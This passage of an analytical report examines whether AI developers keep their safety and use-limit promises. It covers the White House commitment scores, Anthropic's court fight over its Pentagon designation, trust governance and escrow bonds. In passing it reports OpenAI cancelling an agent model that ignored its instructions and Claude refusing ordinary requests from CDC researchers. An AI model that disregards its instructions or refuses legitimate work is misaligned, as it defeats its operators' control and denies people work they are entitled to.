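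OpenAI was also under legal and political pressure when it cancelled GPT-6.1. Florida's attorney general had been suing it since June, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. An agent that ignores its instructions can also drive away customers, so a developer with no interest in safety for its own sake might have cancelled the model too.

Competition may have mattered less than usual during these months, because both companies were holding back at about the same time. Amodei's next step suggests competition still limits what he will do alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws to govern the pace of AI development. In it, he suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help develop its successor. For now, Anthropic will try a 14-day version by itself, less than a quarter of the shortest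 period he suggested for everyone.

In the same essay, Amodei argues that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also promises that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe it could not do so safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but notes that at other times it does not. He also sees no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it could not build AI safely. Unlike the 2023 pledge, which named a threshold, the new one depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so nobody else can tell when they have broken it.

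### Scores for the White House commitments

Sixteen companies made promises to the White House in 2023 and 2024, which allows a larger comparison. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, has a programme to detect insider threats, or reports its models' limitations.

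The researchers looked for answers in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored every company on every question and agreed about 76 per cent of the time. The whole team discussed the scores on which they differed. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7, and Apple came last with 13.3. The average was 53.3 per cent.

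The study did not test whether richer companies did better, but the scores allow a rough comparison. The six most valuable companies (Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon and Meta) averaged about 58 per cent, and the other ten about 51. The gap is small and depends heavily on which companies are in each group. Removing Apple raises the richer group's average to 67 per cent, and removing OpenAI and Anthropic lowers the other group's to 43.

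OpenAI and Anthropic both spent far more than they earned in 2024, yet they had the best scores, ahead of Apple, which made a profit of more than $90 billion that year. Stability AI, which makes image generators and had come close to running out of money, scored 36.7 per cent, the same as the profitable software company Palantir. If wealth affects the scores at all, other differences between the companies largely hide the effect.

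Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety, was a much better predictor of a company's score. The forum's six members averaged 74.4 per cent, and the other companies averaged 40.7. The forum publishes advice that may have helped its members comply, but it also attracts developers that already do this work. Companies that signed early also scored better. Apple did not sign until July 2024, which left it only five months to publish anything before the scoring ended and may explain some of its low score.

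Apple may also do more than it publishes. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for private action, although most of the commitments did not require companies to disclose their actions. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, but a company can have good reasons not to describe its security publicly. A company could also score well on some questions without doing anything. Several did so on labelling AI-generated images and sound because they made no models of that kind.

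Disclosure is much easier to score than restraint, and none of the 30 questions covered whether a company had held back a model or given up revenue. OpenAI came first even though it dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, within the period the researchers examined. They marked it down for failing to show that its trust and safety teams had enough authority or resources, but its promise of computing power for the Superalignment team was not one of the White House commitments. A company with money to spend on reports and technical documents could score well and still abandon promises that became expensive.

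### Rich developers in a crowded race

Money and competition grew together over these years, so their effects on which promises held are hard to separate. In 2019 OpenAI had little income and few serious rivals. By 2026 both it and Anthropic had revenue in the tens of billions of dollars, and neither could count on staying ahead for more than a few months.

A shortage of money is clearly the best explanation only for OpenAI's change of structure in 2019. It also contributed to OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and to DeepMind's earlier decision to sell itself to Google. In the case of the 20 per cent promise, OpenAI was short of chips more than cash. Google and Anthropic both dropped safety pledges when they had plenty of money, so wealth does not guarantee that a developer will keep its word. Money could still help, because nobody knows whether a poorer Anthropic would have dropped its pledge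 a year earlier.

Counting broken promises would not show whether money decided which promises held, even if there were more of them to count. Journalists are more likely to report a broken promise than a kept one. Developers also choose what to promise, as companies do with their emissions targets. OpenAI and Anthropic are not independent cases either, since each watches the other and may pause because the other has.

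The length of the pauses may be more informative than their number. No training pause in 2026 was planned to last much longer than six weeks, which is less than the few months that often separate the leading developers. A developer can pause for that long and still hope to catch up. A promise to pause for a year would be a much harder test, because the developer might permanently lose customers and staff.

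Anthropic may soon face a harder decision about whether to extend its current delay, which it has said it may do if it is not satisfied with its safeguards by January 2027. It also plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by January 15, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). When it decides on the delay, it will have far more cash than when it dropped its pledge in February 2026, but its rivals will be about as close as before. A long extension would be some evidence that the extra money made a difference. If training starts on time, outsiders will need someone who has seen the safeguards to tell them whether Anthropic was ready.

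## What did Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon show?

In February 2026 the United States Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to give up two limits on the military use of its model Claude. It set a deadline and threatened to punish Anthropic for refusing. Nobody had made such a threat against Anthropic for keeping its pledge to pause, or against Google for keeping its ban on weapons work. Financial independence is supposed to help an organisation withstand this kind of pressure.

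### Two limits and a deadline

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out mostly undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control.

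In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

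Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors and that none would ever have a veto over it. If Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

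Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. Hegseth then announced the designation, and Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. That same morning Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him to say "we are very close here".

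### A small contract and a larger threat

The contract itself mattered little to Anthropic financially. It was worth $200 million over two years, so at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7 per cent of the $14 billion revenue run rate the company reported in February 2026.

The designation threatened much more, because many of Anthropic's customers also supply the military. The procurement laws that Hegseth used let the Pentagon exclude a company's products from certain work, including work that contractors do for the Pentagon. A software firm that had built a tool for the army on Claude would have to rebuild it with another model, and might then switch to that model for all its customers.

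Hegseth went further than these laws, announcing that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Amazon and Google, which provide much of Anthropic's computing power, also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, the announcement would have cut Anthropic off from these suppliers, and no company can replace that many data centres at short notice, however much cash it has.

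Anthropic told the California court that the full restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the loss would have been at least 14 per cent of its February run rate and twenty times the most the contract could pay in a year. Anthropic had reason to give a high estimate because it was seeking an injunction, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate.

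There were some early signs of damage. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

Anthropic's growth later made the threat smaller. In the third quarter of 2026, $2 billion was about 3 per cent of its annualised revenue.

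### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. On 9 March the company challenged one designation in a federal court in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
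| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge suspends the designation and the wider bans | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation and most of the wider bans unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Position in early December 2026 | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

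In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the same two limits were in force, and had recorded no supply chain concerns before the dispute. Its only written justification for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced it. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

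The D.C. Circuit reached a different result under a broader law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require hostile intent. In its view, the way Anthropic trained Claude could restrict military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

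The two courts interpreted some of the same evidence differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency, and on a claim that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Lin had noted that the researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An unnamed executive had questioned the use of Claude in what appears to be the same operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

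Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought that FASCSA also required malicious intent. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December, the court had not announced a decision on the request.

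In the meantime, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) warns that contractors who use Claude in covered defence work risk breaching their own contracts. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic's victory in California therefore protects most of its non-military business but has not restored its position with the military.

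### Could Anthropic afford to refuse?

Anthropic had raised $30 billion in February and could have survived a loss of several billion. L was therefore far below R, though it might not have been if Anthropic's cloud suppliers had obeyed Hegseth's announcement. Investors do not seem to have thought the remaining designation very dangerous, since Anthropic's record listing came less than two months after the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation.

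The law probably helped Anthropic at least as much as its money did. Lin suspended the wider bans about a month after Trump and Hegseth announced them, before Anthropic had felt their full effect. Anthropic's money paid for lawyers and would have let the company wait longer for a ruling, but could not have lifted the bans. A start-up that relied on defence contractors for most of its income might have had to give in before any court ruled. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

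Being rich can even make it harder to get help from a court. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". In California, the government cited the rise in Anthropic's valuation as a reason to deny an injunction. Lin answered that the company had done well because her earlier order had protected it. A poorer company could have made a stronger case that the harm was urgent, but it might have gone out of business first.

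Revenue also does not protect a company from a valid legal order. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act and the courts had allowed it, Anthropic could not have used its money to avoid complying. The government chose to exclude Anthropic instead, so the dispute did not test whether a developer can keep a limit on its product when the law compels it to supply that product. Anthropic could do without the Pentagon's revenue, but it still depended on the government to let its other customers and suppliers deal with it.

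### Why did it keep these limits?

On the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its scaling policy, which dropped its pledge to pause. Because the company withdrew that promise in the same week that it kept another by refusing the Pentagon, a general commitment to keeping its word does not explain the refusal. Its finances were the same in both cases.

The two promises differed in how much Anthropic stood to gain by breaking them. Competition with other developers had greatly increased what Anthropic would lose by keeping the pledge to pause, so G was large. Dropping the limits on military use would have saved a contract worth at most 0.7 per cent of annual revenue. Competition mattered little here, although Hegseth had other vendors and Anthropic knew that its refusal might only hand the work to a rival.

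P was also higher, because giving in to a public ultimatum would have been obvious to everyone, including employees who had joined the company because of its principles. Anthropic said in evidence to the court that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". This could be conviction or branding, but Hegseth had made his threats two days before Amodei's final refusal. Unless Anthropic thought that he was bluffing or that he would lose in court, it was knowingly risking far more than the contract.

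The courts disagree about why Anthropic was punished. If Lin is right, the punishment was mainly for speaking out, and the company might have lost only the contract if it had refused quietly. But a quiet refusal would also have been a weaker commitment. Once Amodei had refused in public, he could not back down unnoticed, as Schelling's account of reputation would predict. Publicity raised P, the penalty for giving in, and on Lin's view it also raised L, the penalty for holding firm. If the D.C. Circuit is right, the refusal was enough to bring about the designation, and keeping quiet would not have lowered L.

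### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its contracts do not allow the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems or high-stakes automated decisions, according to a July statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits seem to cover both of Anthropic's and add another.

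The contract language OpenAI published in February helps explain why the Pentagon accepted the company's terms. It let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, but ruled out using them to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it might be able to relax this limit. OpenAI replied that the contract referred to the rules as they stood at the time, so later changes would not loosen the limit. Within days, after strong criticism, OpenAI added an explicit ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", but he may not have been impartial, because OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his company's place.

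OpenAI said that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. This is a weak remedy, because OpenAI would first have to learn of the breach, and the Pentagon could reply that the use was lawful. Ending the contract would not undo any surveillance or attack that had already happened. OpenAI would also lose the income and might receive a designation like Anthropic's. Trump and Hegseth had insisted that Anthropic keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months after the break, so ending the contract might not stop the use immediately.

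In this arrangement the Pentagon makes the promise, and it is up to OpenAI to enforce it. The Pentagon has plenty of other vendors, so it has little to fear from losing one. It would have more reason to keep its promises about AI if all its suppliers insisted on the same limits, or if one of them had something it could not get elsewhere.

### Customers on both sides

Many consumers sided with Anthropic. That weekend Claude overtook OpenAI's ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

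This was a form of enforcement. OpenAI changed its contract within days, although employees and other critics were also pressing it. But deleting an app is easy, many of the people who did so had probably never paid for it, and a one-day surge is weak evidence of how many stayed away. Consumers also cannot see how the Pentagon uses a model on a classified system, so although they could punish OpenAI for what it had signed, they would have found it much harder to punish a later breach.

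Anthropic's business customers, which provide most of its revenue, put pressure on it in the other direction. Those with government contracts had something to lose by staying, so the designation gave them a reason to leave even if they had no objection to the two limits. The government's pressure therefore reached Anthropic through companies that had no part in the dispute. By refusing, Anthropic won over consumers it could lose if it broke its promise, but it also frightened businesses that might leave if it kept the promise. Counting Anthropic's customers, or measuring the share of revenue from the largest, would not have shown that so many of them would respond to the same threat.

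### Limits inside a military system

Anthropic kept its promise in the sense that it never agreed to the two uses, but it could not know whether anyone used Claude for them anyway. It told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that it could not see what military users asked Claude, and could not change the model or shut it down after delivery. Lin called the limits "purely contractual".

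This evidence helped Anthropic in court but exposed a weakness in its promise. The company had to show that it could not sabotage the Pentagon's systems, which meant showing that it could not enforce its own terms there either. If it had kept a way to switch Claude off, it could have enforced its limits better, but the government would have had more reason to fear losing the model in the middle of an operation.

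The military kept using Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It may have stayed within both limits, since Anthropic's terms allowed many military uses. If it had broken one, the public could have found out only through a leak or an official investigation.

A developer can instead train a model to refuse certain requests, so that the limit does not depend on the customer's good faith. The Pentagon tests models before it uses them and would probably notice many such refusals. The D.C. Circuit's ruling also makes this approach riskier. The majority treated the way Anthropic trained Claude as a possible supply chain risk, so a developer that builds its limits more firmly into a model gives the government a stronger case for excluding it.

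OpenAI said it would keep its models on cloud servers, where it could run its own safety checks, and would involve staff with security clearances. This might reveal breaches that Anthropic could not have seen. But those staff could not freely tell the public what they learned, and their access depends on clearances granted by the government. METR and Apollo depend on developers for access in much the same way.

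Anthropic's two limits restrain the Pentagon even less now that it is replacing Claude, because they do not prevent it from doing the same work with another model. They do keep Anthropic out of work it considers wrong or unsafe, and anyone can check that the contract has ended.

### Who should decide?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Nobody outside Anthropic has the power to remove the founders who control half its votes, whereas voters can remove a president. If the company is wrong about autonomous weapons, the soldiers and civilians who bear the consequences will have had no say in its decisions.

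Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made a milder version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of essential technology taking the business and keeping control over lawful uses. Michael made a similar complaint, claiming that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. Anyone planning an operation would reasonably worry about that, though Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms.

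The case for Anthropic begins with the argument that limiting AI to "lawful" uses may not protect people enough. Surveillance law developed when watching millions of people took a great many officials, and AI could remove that practical limit before legislators replace it with a legal one. The government also makes the initial decision about what the law allows, often in secret. A supplier that refuses can make the decision public, as Amodei did, though it cannot change the law. This is close to Gellner's argument that citizens need groups with enough resources to oppose the state. Former judges, retired officers, civil liberties groups and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs in Washington supporting Anthropic.

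Anthropic's supporters can also say that a developer knows its own product's weaknesses. An aircraft manufacturer can warn an air force not to fly in certain weather without taking command of it. This argument is more convincing for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's main concern was reliability, than for surveillance. If a model were reliable at monitoring Americans, Anthropic would be objecting on moral grounds, about which it has no special knowledge.

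Hegseth's objection deserves more or less weight depending largely on how easily the government can use another supplier. Lin's orders left the Pentagon free to choose one, and Hegseth said that he had many. On those facts, Anthropic could refuse to take part in a policy but could not block it, and most people would allow any business that freedom to refuse. The government's wider ban is harder to defend on democratic grounds, since it punished other companies for dealing with a firm that had declined a contract term.

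The objection would be much stronger against a developer with no close rival. Within weeks of designating Anthropic, the government was discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. The National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". If only one company could supply a capability that a country needed for its defence, the company's private rules would in practice be public policy. It would be better able to keep its promises than Anthropic was in February 2026, and voters would have more reason to ask who had authorised it to make them.

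## How can an AI developer's own money be made to bind it?

The money that helped Anthropic refuse the Pentagon would also help it survive the consequences of breaking a promise. To make its promises more credible, a developer can reduce what it gains from breaking them or increase what it loses. It can give control to people who don't share in the profits, put up money that it forfeits after a breach, sign an agreement with its rivals, or publish its promise in a legally enforceable form.

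These arrangements differ in who holds the money or the votes, what event triggers the penalty, who decides whether that event has occurred, and who can change the rules. Even a billion-dollar penalty does little to bind a developer that decides for itself whether it has broken its promise.

### Owners who cannot take the profits

In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained why people may trust a non-profit more than a commercial firm. A non-profit may earn a surplus, but it cannot pay it out to the people who control it. Someone who pays a charity to feed people abroad cannot easily check that the food arrived. The owner of a commercial relief company could keep the money without the donor knowing, but a charity's managers have less reason to cheat because they cannot legally keep the proceeds.

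Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer built a model of this idea in *Not-for-profit Entrepreneurs* (2001). An entrepreneur promises a certain quality, takes the customer's money, and then decides what quality to deliver. The customer cannot prove in court that it fell short, but the entrepreneur dislikes cheating people. Let b be how much she minds each unit of missing quality, and c′(q) what the last unit of quality costs her to produce. If she owns a commercial firm, she keeps every dollar she saves, so she cuts quality until c′(q) = b. If she runs a non-profit, she can enjoy the savings only as perks, such as a nicer office or shorter hours, which are worth a fraction d of their cost to her. She therefore stops cutting sooner, at the point where

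d × c′(q) = b

Suppose that skipping a safety test would save $100,000, and that the entrepreneur would pay $60,000 to avoid having cheated her customers. If she owned a for-profit firm, she would skip the test. In a non-profit, she could take the savings only as perks. If those are worth to her only 40 per cent of what they cost, skipping the test is worth $40,000 and she runs it. Customers can foresee this and will pay a non-profit more, so even a fairly selfish entrepreneur may choose to run a non-profit. Doing so reduces G in the condition P ≥ G + L.

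Making a developer a non-profit works only against temptations that money can satisfy. A researcher who wants to be the first to build AGI will want it just as much at a non-profit. A non-profit also cannot sell shares, which is why OpenAI set up a company when it needed billions for computing power.

Danish foundations show that a charitable owner can control a company that also has ordinary shareholders. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77 per cent of the votes in the drugmaker Novo Nordisk while owning little more than a quarter of its share capital. Christa Børsting and Steen Thomsen found in *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (2017) that foundation-owned companies in Denmark had better reputations than others, paid higher wages and kept their employees longer. Thomsen and other colleagues found in 2018 that such companies also borrowed less and replaced their managers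 less often. Founders who give their companies to foundations may have run them cautiously anyway, and neither study tested whether the companies kept specific promises.

In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's foundation used its votes to change the company's board. After a disagreement about how far to renew the board, the chair and six other directors announced that they would leave, and the foundation's own chair replaced the company's chair. The foundation wanted the company to respond faster to competition in weight-loss drugs. Such an owner can replace a board it disagrees with, but it may do so to make the company more competitive rather than more restrained. Danish law puts a firmer limit on changing the rules, because a foundation's board needs a public authority's consent to amend the foundation's charter.

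### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic separated control from profit in a different way. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who hold a special class of shares (Class T) that lets them elect directors. At first the trust could elect one of five directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), this would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic reached certain milestones. Some milestones concerned funding, so the trust would gain power as investors put in more money.

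*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that by the time of the listing the trust could appoint and remove four of seven directors. The trust has less control over the fourth seat than over the first three because, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, it nominates that director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The founders' votes also decide who fills the board's other three seats. The director who could break a tie between the trust and the founders would therefore be someone both sides had accepted.

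The trust has used its power. Anthropic announced that it had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to the board. He now sits on a safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

However, no particular event obliges the trustees to act. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot dismiss the chief executive, but would have to choose directors willing to do it. They also do not normally decide whether a model is safe enough to release. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that the responsible scaling policy gives this decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the trust must both approve a release if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models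 already pose similar risks. A veto is sensible here because competition makes that argument very tempting.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more direct power on paper. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

Outsiders would find it hard to make Anthropic's trustees do their job. Sharma reports that a shareholder or group can enforce the trust agreement only after holding at least 10 per cent of certain voting shares for a year, and must keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. At the listing's valuation, such a stake would probably cost more than $100 billion, and nobody who first bought shares at the listing could qualify before November 2027. The trustees, the company and the founders have their own rights to enforce the agreement.

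Shareholders can get to court more easily under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations. It requires Anthropic's directors to balance profit against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Anyone with $2 million of shares in a listed company of this kind can sue over that duty. But directors have wide discretion, because they fulfil the duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and one that a reasonable person could have made. People who own no shares cannot sue under this law.

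Changing the trust is difficult too, and Stokel-Walker writes that it takes substantial agreement among several parties. Anthropic's original design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. For three years, outsiders could not read the full terms. As late as 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* complained that the terms were secret. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus four days later.

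The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, as the company explained when it announced an appointment. The founders helped choose the original trustees, so the trust's independence depends partly on the character of people whom Anthropic's leaders trusted.

The trust also has no wealth of its own. Anthropic states in its prospectus that the Class T share carries no economic rights, so the trust receives nothing when the company prospers. This removes one motive for letting Anthropic break a promise, but it also leaves the trust with no income from that success to pay for its own lawyers and engineers. The trust may therefore be too weak to prevent a breach. If the trustees replaced the board and employees threatened to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, the trustees could not offer anyone money to stay. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has large investments outside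 Novo Nordisk, could survive a long dispute much more easily.

### Costs that bind and costs that only impress

Developers often cite their safety spending as a reason to trust them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explain why such spending may prove little. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they sort the possible signals by when the promiser pays and whether the payment depends on what it does later. The table adapts their categories to company examples.

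| Type of commitment | When the promiser pays | What a developer could do | Effect on a later decision to break the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | Sign a contract with a penalty, or stake its reputation in public | Makes a breach more expensive |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Spend $1 billion on safety research | None directly |
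| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Pay for outside evaluations every year | None directly |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | Put money in escrow, meaning in the hands of an independent third party | Makes a breach more expensive |
| Foreclosure guarantee | Not a payment | Build a model without a dangerous ability | Removes the option, if it works |

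A sunk cost can reveal sincerity only if a sincere promiser is willing to pay more than an insincere one. Patell and Guest argue that the insincere one may be willing to pay more, because a state that planned to exploit its advantage later would gain even more from being trusted in the meantime. The same could apply to a developer that wants regulators to leave it alone until it has built a much more powerful model. The developer's safety research may still be useful, and may make its promise cheaper to keep, but doesn't prove that it will keep the promise.

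Patell and Guest describe two further difficulties. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks huge today may seem trivial to the promiser if AI makes it far richer. The second is that the promiser's aims may change, as a company's can when a new chief executive arrives.

A foreclosure guarantee would avoid both, but it is the hardest to achieve. Developers can't yet make a model reliably refuse certain requests, and outsiders would have to confirm that the company had no other model hidden. A company could more easily foreclose an option legally, for example by giving a charity a permanent veto over military sales.

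### How large would a bond have to be?

Money in escrow works much like Williamson's hostages. Let H be the size of the bond and q the chance that a breach actually leads to its loss. Adding the bond to the other expected penalties gives the condition

P + qH ≥ G + L, so H ≥ (G + L − P) / q

A hypothetical developer with revenue of $5 billion a year has promised not to release a model until outside evaluators approve its safeguards. Releasing it early would bring in an extra tenth of a year's revenue, so G is $500 million. Nobody would punish the developer for waiting, so L is zero. If it broke its promise, it would expect to lose $100 million as customers and staff left, and it would have an even chance of forfeiting the bond. The bond must therefore be at least $800 million, which is the remaining $400 million of gain divided by 0.5.

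A developer with revenue of $70 billion might gain $7 billion from the same breach and lose $1.4 billion in other ways, so it would need a bond of $11.2 billion. The large developer has fourteen times as much to gain as the small one. Losing $800 million might also bankrupt the small developer, which would then lose all its future business. A rich developer can lose its bond and carry on, so the bond alone has to be large enough to deter it.

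Being rich makes it easier to post the bond. For Anthropic, $11.2 billion would be less than 5 per cent of the cash it had after its listing. If the money earned 4 per cent a year in escrow and could have earned 10 per cent elsewhere, the arrangement would cost the company about $670 million a year. A start-up with little cash could not make the same promise believable this way, however sincere it was.

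A bond fixed in dollars can soon become too small. Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about fifteen times its revenue for 2025. If the gain from breaking a promise grew as fast, a bond that was just large enough in 2025 might have covered only a fifteenth of that gain a year later. A developer could put up its own shares instead, since their value would tend to rise with its business. Bilanz reports that Anthropic plans to put 5 per cent of its shares in a fund for charities or other support for its mission. Those shares would be worth about $100 billion at the valuation on the first day of trading. But once Anthropic had given them away, it would have no shares in the fund left to forfeit, so the fund could work as a bond only if Anthropic could get the shares back by keeping a promise.

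The custodian also has to know when to return the money, because, as Patell and Guest point out, a promiser could wait until it had its deposit back and then break its word. They suggest leaving something in escrow indefinitely that the promiser can still use, such as AI chips in another country that it operates remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the promiser broke its word. Amazon and Google already hold many of the chips that Anthropic uses, but they are also shareholders in Anthropic and would lose money by cutting off its access. A suitable custodian would gain nothing from the developer's growth or from wrongly declaring a breach.

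American coal mining shows the risk of accepting a company's general wealth in place of a bond. Since 1977, federal law has required mining companies to guarantee that they will restore the land, usually with outside security. Some states let companies that looked financially strong back this promise with their own balance sheets, which is known as self-bonding. In 2015 and 2016, three of the largest coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy with more than $2 billion of self-bonds between them. Regulators then had to negotiate for better security with companies that could no longer pay all their debts.

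### A promise to share the winnings

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI developers agree in advance to give away a large share of any profits above a level no company has ever reached. One such level is 1 per cent of the world's economic output, which is now more than $1 trillion a year. Signing would cost a developer almost nothing unless its profits passed that level, and it may sign willingly because it probably expects never to pay.

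The trigger is fairly easy to check, since accountants already measure profits. But a company that had earned a trillion dollars could afford to fight the agreement for years or move its profits to another business. It might even be powerful enough to persuade a government to release it from the agreement. This is the power shift problem again, because the promise falls due when the company is hardest to punish.

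The clause might also make developers less reckless by reducing what the winner of a race can keep. A model of such a race shows that the size of this effect depends on why they are racing.

### A race in which developers can choose to sign

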